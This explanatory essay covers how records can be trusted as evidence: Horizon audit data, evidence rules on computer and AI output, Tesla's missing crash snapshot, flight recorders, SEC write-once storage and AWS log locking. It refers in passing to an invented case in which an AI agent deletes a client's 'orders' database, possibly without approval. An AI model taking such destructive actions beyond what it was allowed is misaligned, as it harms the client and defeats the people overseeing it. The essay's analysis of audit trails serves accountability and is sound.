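Horizon sent a record of branch activity, including the keys that staff pressed, to an audit store held by Fujitsu. The data was supposed to be permanent, and nobody should have been able to change it. The Post Office had to request any data it wanted from Fujitsu. The contract price covered a certain number of requests a year, and Fujitsu charged extra for each request beyond that, apparently hundreds of pounds.

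The Post Office did not consult the full audit data before deciding how to handle a discrepancy. When it challenged sub-postmasters in court about what they had done, it relied on management data from other systems, including one called Credence. Credence was a poor substitute for the audit data because it did not always record keystrokes and its times differed from Fujitsu's by an hour. In 2011 the auditors Ernst & Young also found that some users could, without approval, change reports that might serve as audit evidence.

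In October 2012, a customer at the Lepton branch paid a phone bill of £76.09. Credence showed that the sub-postmaster had reversed the payment, so the Post Office billed him for it. He paid, but denied the reversal and hired a forensic accountant. When a Fujitsu engineer checked the audit data, he found that the sub-postmaster had not reversed the payment. Fraser points out that if the sub-postmaster had paid without disputing the bill, the Post Office would have kept money it was not owed and the error would not have emerged.

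Fraser called the audit data the best evidence available. In many years there were more than 100,000 routine corrections, and he accepted that the Post Office could not check the data for every one. But he saw no good reason not to consult it in a serious dispute, least of all in a prosecution.

### Why intact audit data did not prove the accounts right

Even the best available evidence could contain a false account. In a hypothetical example, a branch starts the period with £10,000 in cash and receives a delivery of £2,000, which a software fault records twice. There are no other transactions.

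1. Horizon writes two entries of £2,000 for one delivery.
2. The audit store receives both entries and preserves them exactly.
3. At the end of the period, Horizon calculates that the branch should have £14,000.
4. The sub-postmaster counts £12,000, so Horizon shows a shortfall of £2,000.
5. An engineer extracts the audit data, confirms that nobody has altered it, and repeats the sum. It comes to £14,000 again.

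The engineer has done nothing wrong, and no money is missing. A shortfall was the difference between the cash counted and the figure Horizon had calculated, so an error in that figure looked the same as a theft.

The audit data might still have helped someone who was looking for a fault rather than alterations. For example, two deliveries with only one set of keystrokes would be suspicious. But spotting this takes access to the data and a good knowledge of how the software normally behaves, and it may not work if Fujitsu's staff inserted an entry that looked like the sub-postmaster's own. The evidence at trial also included gaps and duplicates in the audit store's entries.

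The Post Office's expert said the audit record could contain only events that originated at the counter, and Fraser accepted this as accurate. This is hard to reconcile with Fraser's findings on remote access, unless the expert was describing how Fujitsu meant the audit store to work.

The bugs were exposed mostly by another set of records, Fujitsu's incident reports and its list of known errors. The sub-postmasters' expert and his team went through many thousands of these documents. The Post Office had earlier played down their relevance. Fujitsu produced thousands of the known-error records only in 2019, some of them after the trial had ended.

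### The presumption that the computer was right

A sub-postmaster facing a criminal charge had no such team, and the law favoured the party relying on computer records. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had previously placed the burden on that party. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that the party had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing the record inaccurate because of improper use. It also had to show that the computer "was operating properly", or that any fault had not affected the record.

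In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 without a replacement. Parliament passed the repeal in 1999, and from 2000 the courts presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that the Post Office had argued for this change in its response to the Law Commission, and then used the new presumption to convict more than 700 sub-postmasters.

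A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may not have been working correctly. The prosecution must then prove that it was. Rebutting the presumption was hard for a sub-postmaster, who could see transaction logs for only 42 days (later 60) and had to print them on till rolls. Fujitsu held the keystroke data and the fault reports, so a defendant in effect needed the other side's records to find evidence of a fault.

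Section 69 might not have protected the sub-postmasters. The obvious witness to Horizon's reliability would have come from Fujitsu, and Fraser found that Fujitsu had not always given the Post Office accurate information. But the prosecution would at least have had to produce some evidence that Horizon worked, which the defence could have challenged.

### Is the presumption worth keeping?

The best argument for the presumption is that proving each time that an ordinary system was working would take up a great deal of court time, usually with no benefit. Computer records now appear in a large share of prosecutions, including high-volume ones such as driving offences. The Ministry of Justice points out that if section 69 came back today, it could cover everything from a bank's accounting software to text messages. New Law Journal warns that any change could have a major effect on how quickly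 courts complete cases. In National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*, the government also concedes that reform would not protect against a party that misleads the court.

The other argument is that most systems are reliable, which is true but of little help here. The Post Office's barrister suggested that a sub-postmaster was more likely to be hit by lightning than to lose money through a Horizon bug. Fraser disagreed, and even if the comparison had been right, it would not have shown whether a bug caused a particular shortfall.

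Suppose branches balance their accounts a million times, the software creates a false shortfall once in every 10,000 times, and theft causes a real one equally often. The software is right 99.99 per cent of the time, but it caused 100 of the 200 shortfalls. Honest mistakes at the counter would add more shortfalls. A court sees only cases with a shortfall, so the system's overall accuracy is little evidence of whether a particular defendant stole anything.

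Courts could keep the presumption for records that nobody disputes, and require a party relying on a disputed record to disclose the audit data, the known faults and the logs of privileged access. Fraser made much the same distinction for the audit data. An undisputed speeding case would cost no more than it does now, and a sub-postmaster could have had an expert examine the disclosed material.

### Reform since 2025

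Between 21 January and 15 April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption. It suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, including AI output, and excluding material that a device merely captures. The reform would cover Horizon's accounts but not text messages, photographs, breathalyser readings or reports of data extracted from mobile phones. Lawyers could argue either way about an AI agent's transcript, because it captures messages but also contains entries that the harness generates about what ran.

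Progress has been slow. In March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment on computer evidence from Baroness Chakrabarti. Lord Beamish supported it and complained that the government had put the issue in the "too hard to deal with" category (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). A minister, Lord Stockwood, has since spoken of work to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. In September 2026, seventeen months after the call for evidence closed, the ministry was still promising on its page to summarise the responses "in due course".

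### Certificates under the US federal rules

A company can introduce its own computer records in US federal courts in several ways, and a written certificate from an employee is often enough.

Rule 803(6), the business-records exception to the rule against hearsay, admits a record that a business made at about the time of the event and kept as part of its regular activity. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers as true. An employee can establish that the record meets these conditions in person or by certificate. The opponent must then show that the source of the record, or the way the business prepared it, makes it untrustworthy. As in England, this is difficult for someone who cannot inspect the system.

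Two further rules let a party authenticate electronic evidence without calling a witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process generated, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. Both rules require certification by a qualified person and advance notice to the other side. To certify a copy, that person normally compares its digest with that of the original. The person certifying the evidence may work for the company whose records are in dispute.

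| Rule | What the certificate supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 803(6), with a certificate under 902(11) | The business made and kept the record in the ordinary way | Whether the software wrote it correctly |
| 902(13) | The record came from a process that produces accurate results | Whether this particular result is right, and whether anything is missing |
| 902(14) | The copy matches the original | Whether the original was true, or someone had already changed it |

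In the invented case of the deleted database, suppose the company has changed entry two to show the engineer's approval. An employee who doesn't know about the change copies the log, finds that the company's log and the copy both have the digest e617, and signs a certificate correctly stating that they match, even though the log is false.

Such a certificate still has some value because a named person vouches for the record under penalty for lying, and it is good evidence that nobody copied the record carelessly or that someone else did not alter it later. But it does not remove the need to trust the company. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, stresses that a certificate under Rule 902(13) covers authenticity and does not assure reliability. The distinction is less clear in an older rule, 901(b)(9), which allows a party to authenticate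 a record by showing that the process behind it gives accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a memo to the committee that criticises that rule for confusing authenticity with reliability.

### The stalled Rule 707

The committee proposed a new rule, 707, to deal with reliability directly. Its original wording, given in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would count as expert testimony if it came from a human witness. Such evidence would have to meet the standards for expert testimony, including sufficient data and reliable methods. Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, reproduces law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of the gap in the current rules, none of which squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT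 identified the defendant as the culprit.

After a public comment period from August 2025 to February 2026, the committee narrowed the draft to AI and added a notice requirement. The new version would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. An accompanying note suggests questions for judges to consider that would also have been useful in the Horizon cases: what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it.

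In May 2026 the committee decided not to put the new draft out for comment. Its parent committee took no action in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* notes that the committee scheduled an October symposium on whether it needed the rule. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

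Even if the rule survives, it may not cover most agent logs. It would probably apply to an AI system's analysis of a thousand transcripts if a party offered that analysis without an expert. But an entry recording that an agent sent a command at 09:14:31 is not an expert opinion. A company could still introduce the entry with a certificate from its own staff, and the other side would have to find evidence that the entry was wrong.

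## Tesla's crash data in the lawsuit over a 2019 Autopilot death

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, Tesla told the plaintiffs that it had never received the most important record of the crash. But the record had been on Tesla's servers since a few minutes after the impact.

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that controls steering and speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. He had dropped his phone and was looking for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her family sued Tesla in 2021 and Angulo sued in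 2022, arguing that Autopilot was defective.

### One record, two copies

After a serious crash, a Tesla normally packs its data into a single file, which Tesla calls a snapshot, and sends it to the company. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla's system then unpacks the file and spreads the contents across its servers, and Tesla can then make a video of what the car detected and how it responded. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which draws on the trial transcripts but firmly takes the plaintiffs' side, reports that the snapshot from the 2019 crash held video, sensor data and messages from the car's internal network.

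The car started uploading its crash data immediately after the crash, at 9.14 p.m. Thadani and Siddiqui reported in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's server confirmed receipt and the car then "unlinked" its own copy, which was standard practice for Teslas. Unlinking removes a file from the computer's directory, but the contents stay in memory until something overwrites them. According to Electrek, Tesla's server logs show that the file arrived by 18:16 Pacific time, or 9.16 p.m. in Florida.

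Two minutes after the crash, Tesla had the only copy that anyone could open by ordinary means. The other copy was in a metal box in the wrecked car and had been marked for deletion.

### What Tesla told the police and the plaintiffs

Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol asked Tesla for the crash data in May 2019. He testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he didn't need a subpoena and dictated what to put in a letter instead. Riso followed the instructions and received call logs and a copy of the owner's manual, but no Autopilot data.

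In June he took the computers that ran the car's central screen and Autopilot to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told him it was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew this account after finding evidence against it. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that the computer can start updating its software when it powers up, so switching it on put the deleted snapshot at risk.

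The plaintiffs requested the crash data and the video in May 2023. Tesla produced camera footage and diagnostic logs, but said it had no snapshot and so could not make the video. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the highway patrol, which had kept them for five years.

Tesla proposed powering up the Autopilot computer to see what was on it. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known as greentheonly who had spent years taking such computers apart, told Thadani and Siddiqui that he would have advised the same thing if he had wanted to destroy evidence. Specialists instead made an exact copy of the memory chip, including the areas that the directory no longer listed. In October 2024 greentheonly opened the copy on his laptop and within minutes found data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

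The plaintiffs' experts later recovered the whole snapshot. Electrek reports that Moore also found its file name, its location on Tesla's server and its digest, so the plaintiffs could demand that specific file, which Tesla then produced. Electrek dates Tesla's admission that it had the data to May 2025, but the court's order of 14 April already records that admission.

### Tesla's explanation

Tesla called its failure to find the snapshot a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. Its system normally indexes each snapshot under the number of the Autopilot computer that sent it, and the unpacked files under a number for the trip. Tesla said it had searched for both numbers, found neither and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. He told the jury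 that Tesla would never have thought of hiding the data, because it showed that McGee had time to react.

This explains why the search failed, but not why both index entries were missing. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the server copy. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* records that a Tesla engineer could not explain at trial how the data had been deleted or moved. Tesla eventually produced the file, so any deletion must have been incomplete. That could have left the file without its index entries, but so could an indexing fault. The best evidence of which happened would be a log of who had accessed or changed the file, and Tesla also kept that log.

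Judge Beth Bloom refused the plaintiffs' requests to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial or, failing that, to treat the defect as proved. According to the District Court's order, she was not persuaded that Tesla had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy it, but she found it negligent and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and testing the snapshot. She noted that the plaintiffs had everything they had asked for three months before the trial, so the delay had not damaged their case.

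That is fair if Tesla made an honest mistake, but it gives companies little reason to search harder. The court saw little harm beyond the expense because the plaintiffs had recovered the snapshot, but if they had not, nobody would have known there was anything to penalise.

A judge in another Florida lawsuit, over a 2021 crash, was much harsher. In October 2025 he found that Tesla had wilfully or deliberately disregarded court orders, according to Electrek's *Judge sanctions Tesla for ‘willful’ and ‘deliberate’ violations in fatal crash lawsuit*. Tesla had said it could not locate any reports of a certain kind of test incident, but it had thousands of pages of them. Electrek's later article on the *Benavides* appeal mistakenly attributes this finding to Bloom.

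### The verdict and the appeal

Both sides relied on the recovered data at trial. A video made from the data shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, or 1.9 and 1.3 seconds away at 62 miles per hour. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) adds that the car gave one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds, including one that the car would not brake because McGee's foot was on the accelerator.

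In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share is about $43 million, and ordered Tesla alone to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

The argument over the missing data may well have increased the award. Tesla complains in its motion that three witnesses testified only about the data. Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data could not justify punitive damages but, by Tesla's account, let the plaintiffs argue that it showed Tesla knew Autopilot was defective. Tesla's objection to this is reasonable, because nothing it did after the crash could change the car's design. Its claim that the court found there was no cover-up is weaker, because Bloom found only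 that there was too little evidence of one.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, as Bolado (2026) reported in *Tesla Can't Escape $243M Autopilot Crash Verdict*. Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

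### Proving that a record exists

If Tesla had signed every snapshot and linked them in a hash chain on its servers, the chain would have passed verification throughout the dispute, and Tesla could still have sincerely told the plaintiffs that it had no snapshot from this car. Signatures and hash chains help people check a record they already have, but these plaintiffs first had to establish that the record existed and then find someone who could read it.

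They managed this because some of the evidence was outside Tesla's control. The Autopilot computer, which the police had held since June 2019, still contained the server's confirmation and the file's digest, which together amounted to a receipt. If Tesla's system had sent the same receipt to a regulator on the night of the crash, the plaintiffs could have proved in 2023 that the file existed without using a forensic laboratory, though they would still have needed Tesla to hand over the contents. As with OpenAI's first batch of transcripts, exposing the gap required a second source.

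The plaintiffs were also lucky that the evidence survived, because a software update could have overwritten it and the computer could easily have been scrapped with the car. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises Tesla owners to ask their insurer to keep a wrecked car until they know what happened. That may no longer be enough, since greentheonly says Tesla has tightened access so much that he could not extract the data after a similar crash today.

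### Who controls a flight recorder

Investigators of airliner crashes depend much less on luck. US airliners must carry a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder, so investigators know before they arrive that both should exist. Federal rules also specify what the data recorder must store, including whether the autopilot is on.

After an accident, the airline must preserve the wreckage and the recorders until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, takes custody. Until then, nobody may move the wreckage except to rescue people, protect the public or prevent further damage. The NTSB normally reads the recorders in its own laboratory in Washington. By law, only the NTSB decides who tests the evidence, how they test it and who may be present. The airline and the manufacturer usually contribute engineers to the investigation, but their lawyers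 and insurers may not take part. Anyone who knowingly conceals a part of the aircraft can go to prison for up to ten years.

Under such rules, Riso would not have visited the service centre. An investigator would have collected the computer, and Tesla's technician would have touched it only if the NTSB had asked him to.

An accident in January 2024 exposed two limits of the system. A panel came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and the voice recorder recorded over the relevant two hours because nobody stopped it in time. Boeing then told the NTSB that it could find no paperwork for the earlier factory work in which its staff had removed the panel. Custody of the recorders didn't help with this, because any such paperwork would have been Boeing's, and even a federal investigator has trouble telling a lost record from one that nobody made.

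The NTSB also investigates car crashes, but it selects only a few. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes the agency's finding that a driver in Texas had fully pressed the accelerator. The NTSB did not investigate the Key Largo crash, according to a statement quoted in the same Florida court's *Omnibus Order on Parties’ Motions in Limine*.

### The US rule on car recorders

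Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash. Carmakers don't have to fit one, but under a federal rule known as Part 563, any recorder they do fit must save at least fifteen items, including speed, accelerator position, whether the brakes were on and whether the driver wore a seat belt. The rule originally required five seconds of data before the crash, with two readings a second. In December 2024 the road safety regulator decided to extend this to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second, for future cars.

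Two of the rule's provisions would have been useful in *Benavides*. When an airbag deploys, the recorder must lock the data so that nothing can overwrite it. The carmaker must also ensure that a tool for reading the data is commercially available, so that outsiders can read it without the company's help.

But neither provision covers a snapshot like Tesla's. Part 563 excludes video, and it does not require a recorder to save whether a driver-assistance system was on, what it detected or whether it warned the driver. In a crash like McGee's, the required data would include his speed and his use of the accelerator, but nothing about Autopilot. Recording the driver's actions but not the system's makes it easier to blame the driver.

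| | Airliner flight recorders | Car event data recorder | Tesla's snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law require it? | Yes | No, but it sets minimum contents | No |
| Does it cover the automated system? | Yes, including whether the autopilot is on | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Who controls it after a crash? | The NTSB | The car's owner or lessee | Tesla, once the upload is complete |
| Who can read it? | The NTSB | Anyone with the tool and legal authority | Tesla, or a specialist with the car's computer |

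The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in an event data recorder the property of the car's owner or lessee. Others generally need that person's consent or a court order to access the data, with exceptions for purposes such as federal safety investigations and emergency medical care. The Act would have done little for the Benavides family, since McGee owned the car. It also applies only to data held in the recorder, so it gave neither McGee nor the family any right to the copy on Tesla's servers.

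## Broker-dealer records under US securities rules

No safety rule governed how Tesla indexed its crash snapshots or how long it kept them. US broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or on their own account, have much less freedom. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, specifies which records they must preserve, in what form, and who must be able to give regulators a copy.

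Rule 17a-4 dates from 1948. The current text, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires a firm to keep its daily record of trades for at least six years and all communications about its business for at least three. It does not mention AI. If a broker-dealer's AI agent emails a customer about a trade, the firm presumably has to keep the email, but the rule does not refer to the agent's reasoning or tool calls. Logging duties written specifically for AI, such as those in the EU AI Act, are much newer. Rule 17a-4 is useful here because it limits a firm's power over records that the firm creates and stores.

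### Write-once storage

In 1997 the SEC set conditions for keeping these records electronically. The main one was that the format had to be non-rewriteable and non-erasable, which the industry calls write once, read many (WORM). The usual medium at the time was an optical disk such as a CD-ROM. A firm could not edit such a disk but could lose or replace it, so a serial number on each disk was a sensible precaution, and the rule still requires one.

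The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) recounts that in 2003 the agency allowed systems that combine hardware and software controls to prevent changes to records, and in 2019 it confirmed that software alone was enough. Unlike an optical disk, whose material prevents rewriting, software provides protection that depends on who can change its settings.

Write-once storage also doesn't protect a record before it arrives. Many firms work in ordinary systems, where records change all day, and copy the results into write-once storage afterwards. If someone alters a record before it is copied, the storage preserves the false version. The software company in the invented deletion case could have done this by editing its log at 9.50.

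WORM copies were hard to search, so SEC staff usually asked for records from a firm's everyday system. They asked for the WORM copy when they suspected someone had altered a record. The WORM copy therefore served as a second record for comparison, although the firm held both.

### The audit-trail alternative

Firms complained that they were paying for systems whose only purpose was to satisfy the rule. Under the 2022 amendment, which broker-dealers had to follow from May 2023, a firm can instead keep its records in its everyday system if that system keeps a complete, time-stamped trail of every change. The trail must include what changed, when, and who made the change if a person did, and it must allow the firm to re-create the original.

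Suppose a firm's final record for Tuesday shows that a customer bought 1,000 shares, and on Wednesday a clerk changes the number to 100. A WORM store would not allow the change, so the clerk would have to add a correction as a new record. An audit-trail system would allow it but keep the old number, the time of the change and the clerk's identifier. The firm has to produce the trail only on request, so an examiner will see only the new number unless they request the trail as well as the record.

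Several trade associations wanted a looser standard that required "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because it wanted a specific result that examiners could test. This was a good decision because an examiner can have someone change a dummy record and then ask for the original, whereas people can argue for months about whether a control is appropriate.

The audit trail probably protects records from the firm itself less well than WORM storage does, although the SEC intended the two to protect records equally well. The rule requires a complete trail, but it does not require anyone outside the firm to administer the trail or hold a digest of it. An employee with direct access to the database might be able to change both the record and the trail, much as Fujitsu's support staff could change Horizon accounts for years without leaving a log. Such a change would be illegal but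 might leave no evidence. The dummy-record test would not reveal this weakness, because it uses the normal route for making changes.

A firm that gives up its WORM store also loses the separate copy that examiners used when they were suspicious. The firm must still have a backup system or some other protection against losing access to its records, but it runs that too, and a backup may copy the altered version.

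The trail also starts later than the SEC first proposed. The draft covered interim versions of a record, and firms asked whether they would have to track every change to a list of trades that they update all day. The SEC removed the reference to interim versions and confirmed that the requirement applies only to the final daily record. This saves a lot of storage, but firms need not keep a trail of changes made before the record becomes final.

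### Who can hand the records over

Before the amendment, a firm that relied on electronic storage had to appoint a third party that could access its system and download records. The third party filed a written promise, called an undertaking, to supply records to regulators if the firm failed to do so.

In 2021 the SEC proposed to replace the third party with a senior officer of the firm. Firms had argued that the requirement was outdated and that giving an outsider access to client information exposed them to leaks and hacking. NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, objected that the third party gave regulators an independent way to get the records, which encouraged firms to cooperate from the start. The SEC decided to let each firm choose between the two. It expected some firms to prefer an officer for security reasons, and others to be comfortable with an outside company, which might already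 store their records.

The third party must have no affiliation with the firm. The firm can instead designate an executive officer, who must belong to senior management and have access to the records, directly or through a specialist. The officer can appoint up to two employees as deputies and up to three as specialists.

Both sign the same undertaking, but its value depends on whether the firm is disorganised or dishonest. The third party downloads a record only after the firm has failed to do so and has received reasonable notice, so the firm can still cause some delay. The firm could withhold the record altogether only by cutting off the third party's access, which would break the rule and look very suspicious.

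The executive officer, deputies and specialists all work for the firm, so a firm determined to withhold records can tell them all to do nothing. The officer remains responsible for the undertaking whatever the deputies do, which gives at least one senior person a good reason to resist such an instruction. But the regulator no longer has a way to get the records without relying on the firm's staff.

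The officer is more useful when records are disorganised. The SEC expects the officer to have documentation of everywhere the firm keeps required records, and the firm must maintain the information needed to find them. If a similar rule had applied to Tesla, the missing index entries would probably have been a violation in themselves, whether somebody deleted them or the software failed.

The firms' concern about security is reasonable, since an outsider with access to every client record would attract hackers. An outsider that held only digests of the records would pose much less risk, but it could not supply the records themselves.

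An outside company that stores a firm's records traditionally had to promise to let the SEC examine them and to provide complete copies. Cloud providers objected that they could not do this because their customers control access and often encrypt the files. Since January 2023, a provider may instead promise to help as far as it can and not to block access, provided that the firm can reach the records on its own.

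| Who makes the promise | What regulators should get | How a firm could break the rule and still obstruct them |
|---|---|---|
| Designated third party | The records, if the firm fails to supply them | Cut off the third party's access |
| Designated executive officer | The records, from an employee of the firm | Tell the officer and staff to refuse |
| Traditional outside custodian | Examination of the records and complete copies | Stop sending it records |
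| Cloud provider using the newer promise | Technical help and no interference | Encrypt the records and withhold the key |

Using a custodian also carries risks. The SEC introduced the rule on outside custodians in 1977, partly because a company might refuse to surrender a broker's records over unpaid fees. The same problem has returned with newer technology. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which examines most broker-dealers, has found contracts that let a provider delete records if the firm does not pay. The SEC considers such terms inconsistent with the rule.

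All these promises are made to regulators, and the cloud provider's also extends to a trustee winding up the firm. They give a customer who disputes a trade no right of access to verify the records. The customer may persuade a regulator to look, which a sub-postmaster could not do.

### Building separation on a cloud service

Rule 17a-4 states what a storage system must achieve and lets the firm decide how to build it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells the usual components, and anyone who keeps agent logs can use them. A customer normally has several accounts, with a management account that controls the rest. Suppose the software company in the deletion case runs its agent in one of these accounts.

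AWS's *Security OU* recommends a separate account solely for storing logs, so that an intruder or agent that takes over the agent's account does not automatically gain control of the logs. The company can also give the log-delivery software permission to add files but not delete them. Both measures are well worth having against a misbehaving agent, but they are much weaker against the company, because whoever administers the log account can grant permission to delete.

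A retention lock can bind administrators as well. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes. In compliance mode, no user, not even the root user (the account's most powerful login), can delete or overwrite a locked file or shorten its retention period. In governance mode, users with a special permission can do all of these. A company that says its logs are "locked" should therefore say which mode it uses. A separate feature, the legal hold, keeps a file locked with no end date, but any user with the right permission can remove it.

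Even in compliance mode, the customer sets the retention period, and a period attached to an individual file overrides the store's default. Someone with the right permission could upload an embarrassing log and lock it for only a day, unless the store's policy sets a minimum. The lock also applies only to a particular version of a file. A user can still add a newer version with the same name, or send an ordinary delete request that hides the file behind a marker. The locked version still exists, so an expert should ask for every version.

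According to AWS, the company can remove a file early in compliance mode only by deleting the account. AWS (2022) announced that a management account could close other accounts without logging in to them. The company then has 90 days to reopen the account before AWS deletes its contents. This process is slow and conspicuous, and an investigator who acts within the 90 days may be able to save the evidence. But if nobody outside the company is watching, records that should be locked for six years can be destroyed in about three months.

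CloudTrail, another AWS service, goes further because AWS, not the customer, does the recording and holds the signing key. It logs requests by users and software to AWS services, such as a request to delete a server. If the customer switches on validation, AWS also produces a digest file every hour. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains that this file lists the log files delivered in that hour, with the digest of each, and includes the previous digest file's signature. AWS signs each digest file with its own private key.

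Suppose the agent deleted the "orders" database through an AWS request, and the company wants to remove that request from the CloudTrail log:

1. The company edits the log file, whose digest no longer matches the one in the hourly digest file.
2. It changes the digest file to match, but AWS's signature on that file is no longer valid.
3. It cannot produce a new signature because AWS holds the private key.
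4. It deletes both files, but the next digest file still refers to the missing one.

The company's own hash chain lacked this protection. The company could also delete every later digest file, but AWS delivers one even for an hour with no activity, so the missing hours would need an explanation. The explanation may be innocent, since a service failure or a mistake in the store's permissions can delay delivery, in which case AWS tries again later.

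The verifier has to trust AWS not to sign a false file for a customer. That seems reasonable in a dispute of this size, because AWS would gain little by doing so and could lose a lot of business.

The company can still switch CloudTrail off. AWS then delivers a final digest file, which can cover events up to the request to stop. When logging resumes, a new chain of digest files begins, with no link to the old one. An expert can see the gap but not what happened during it. If the company uses one trail for all its accounts, users in the agent's account cannot switch it off or change what it logs, according to AWS's *Creating a trail for an organization*. The management account can, as can an account it delegates the job to.

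| Power | Who still has it | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Stop CloudTrail | The management account or its delegate | A gap in the digest files |
| Choose which requests CloudTrail logs | The management account or its delegate | The change of settings, if CloudTrail logged it |
| Shorten an existing lock | Nobody in compliance mode; users with a special permission in governance mode | A log of requests to the store, if the company kept one |
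| Give new files a short lock | Anyone with permission to set retention periods | The expiry date on each file |
| Close the log account | The management account, or the log account's root user | The closed account, for 90 days |
| Decide what the company's own software sends to the store | The company's developers | Nothing, without a second record |

The management account appears so often in the table because the separation is between teams in one company. That separation would constrain the company itself only if an outside custodian controlled the log account and the company could not close it.

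CloudTrail also could not settle the main question in the deletion case, which is whether the client's engineer approved the deletion. It might record the request that deleted the database, but the approval would be logged in the company's own software. The company can send that log to the locked store too, but the store would keep a false entry reading "Approval: client's engineer" as permanently as a true one.

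### Messages that never reached the store

Write-once storage prevents stored records from being changed, but the firm and its staff still decide what to store, so it doesn't make the records independent of the firm. A series of US enforcement cases over staff messages shows how large the gaps in a firm's records can be.

On 17 December 2021, J.P. Morgan Securities admitted that its staff had discussed business in text messages, WhatsApp and personal email on their own devices. This went on from January 2018 to November 2020, according to IAPP. Constantine Cannon (2021) reports that supervisors and senior employees took part, and that the firm preserved none of the messages and so could not provide information in response to subpoenas. The firm agreed to pay $125 million (SEC, *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures*, 2021). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates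 derivatives, ordered J.P. Morgan companies to pay another $75 million (CFTC, 2021).

On 27 September 2022, the SEC (2022) announced that 15 broker-dealers and an affiliated investment adviser had admitted similar failures and would pay more than $1.1 billion. Fines from the CFTC brought the total to $1.8 billion, according to Orrick's *SEC, CFTC fine Wall Street firms $1.8 billion* (2022). Orrick also reports that, according to the SEC, the firms had failed to preserve most of the off-channel messages that staff sent between January 2018 and September 2021. In August 2024, another 26 firms agreed to pay more than $390 million. After a further round of penalties that September, InvestmentNews' *SEC hits nearly a dozen firms with $88M in penalties* put the total from both regulators at more than $3.28 billion.

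A perfect write-once store would not have prevented any of this, because it could have kept every message it received intact while the ones that mattered were on somebody's phone. Rule 17a-4 requires a system to verify automatically that it stores records completely and accurately, but the SEC designed this check for records that enter the system, so the check cannot detect a WhatsApp message that nobody submitted.

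The firms' admissions are strong evidence that the gap in records was common, but they don't show that most staff were hiding something, since many may have texted for convenience. The penalties also show that a legal duty to preserve business messages adds to the technology by making firms liable for missing records. Without that duty, a firm could have said it had no record of a conversation and faced no further consequences.

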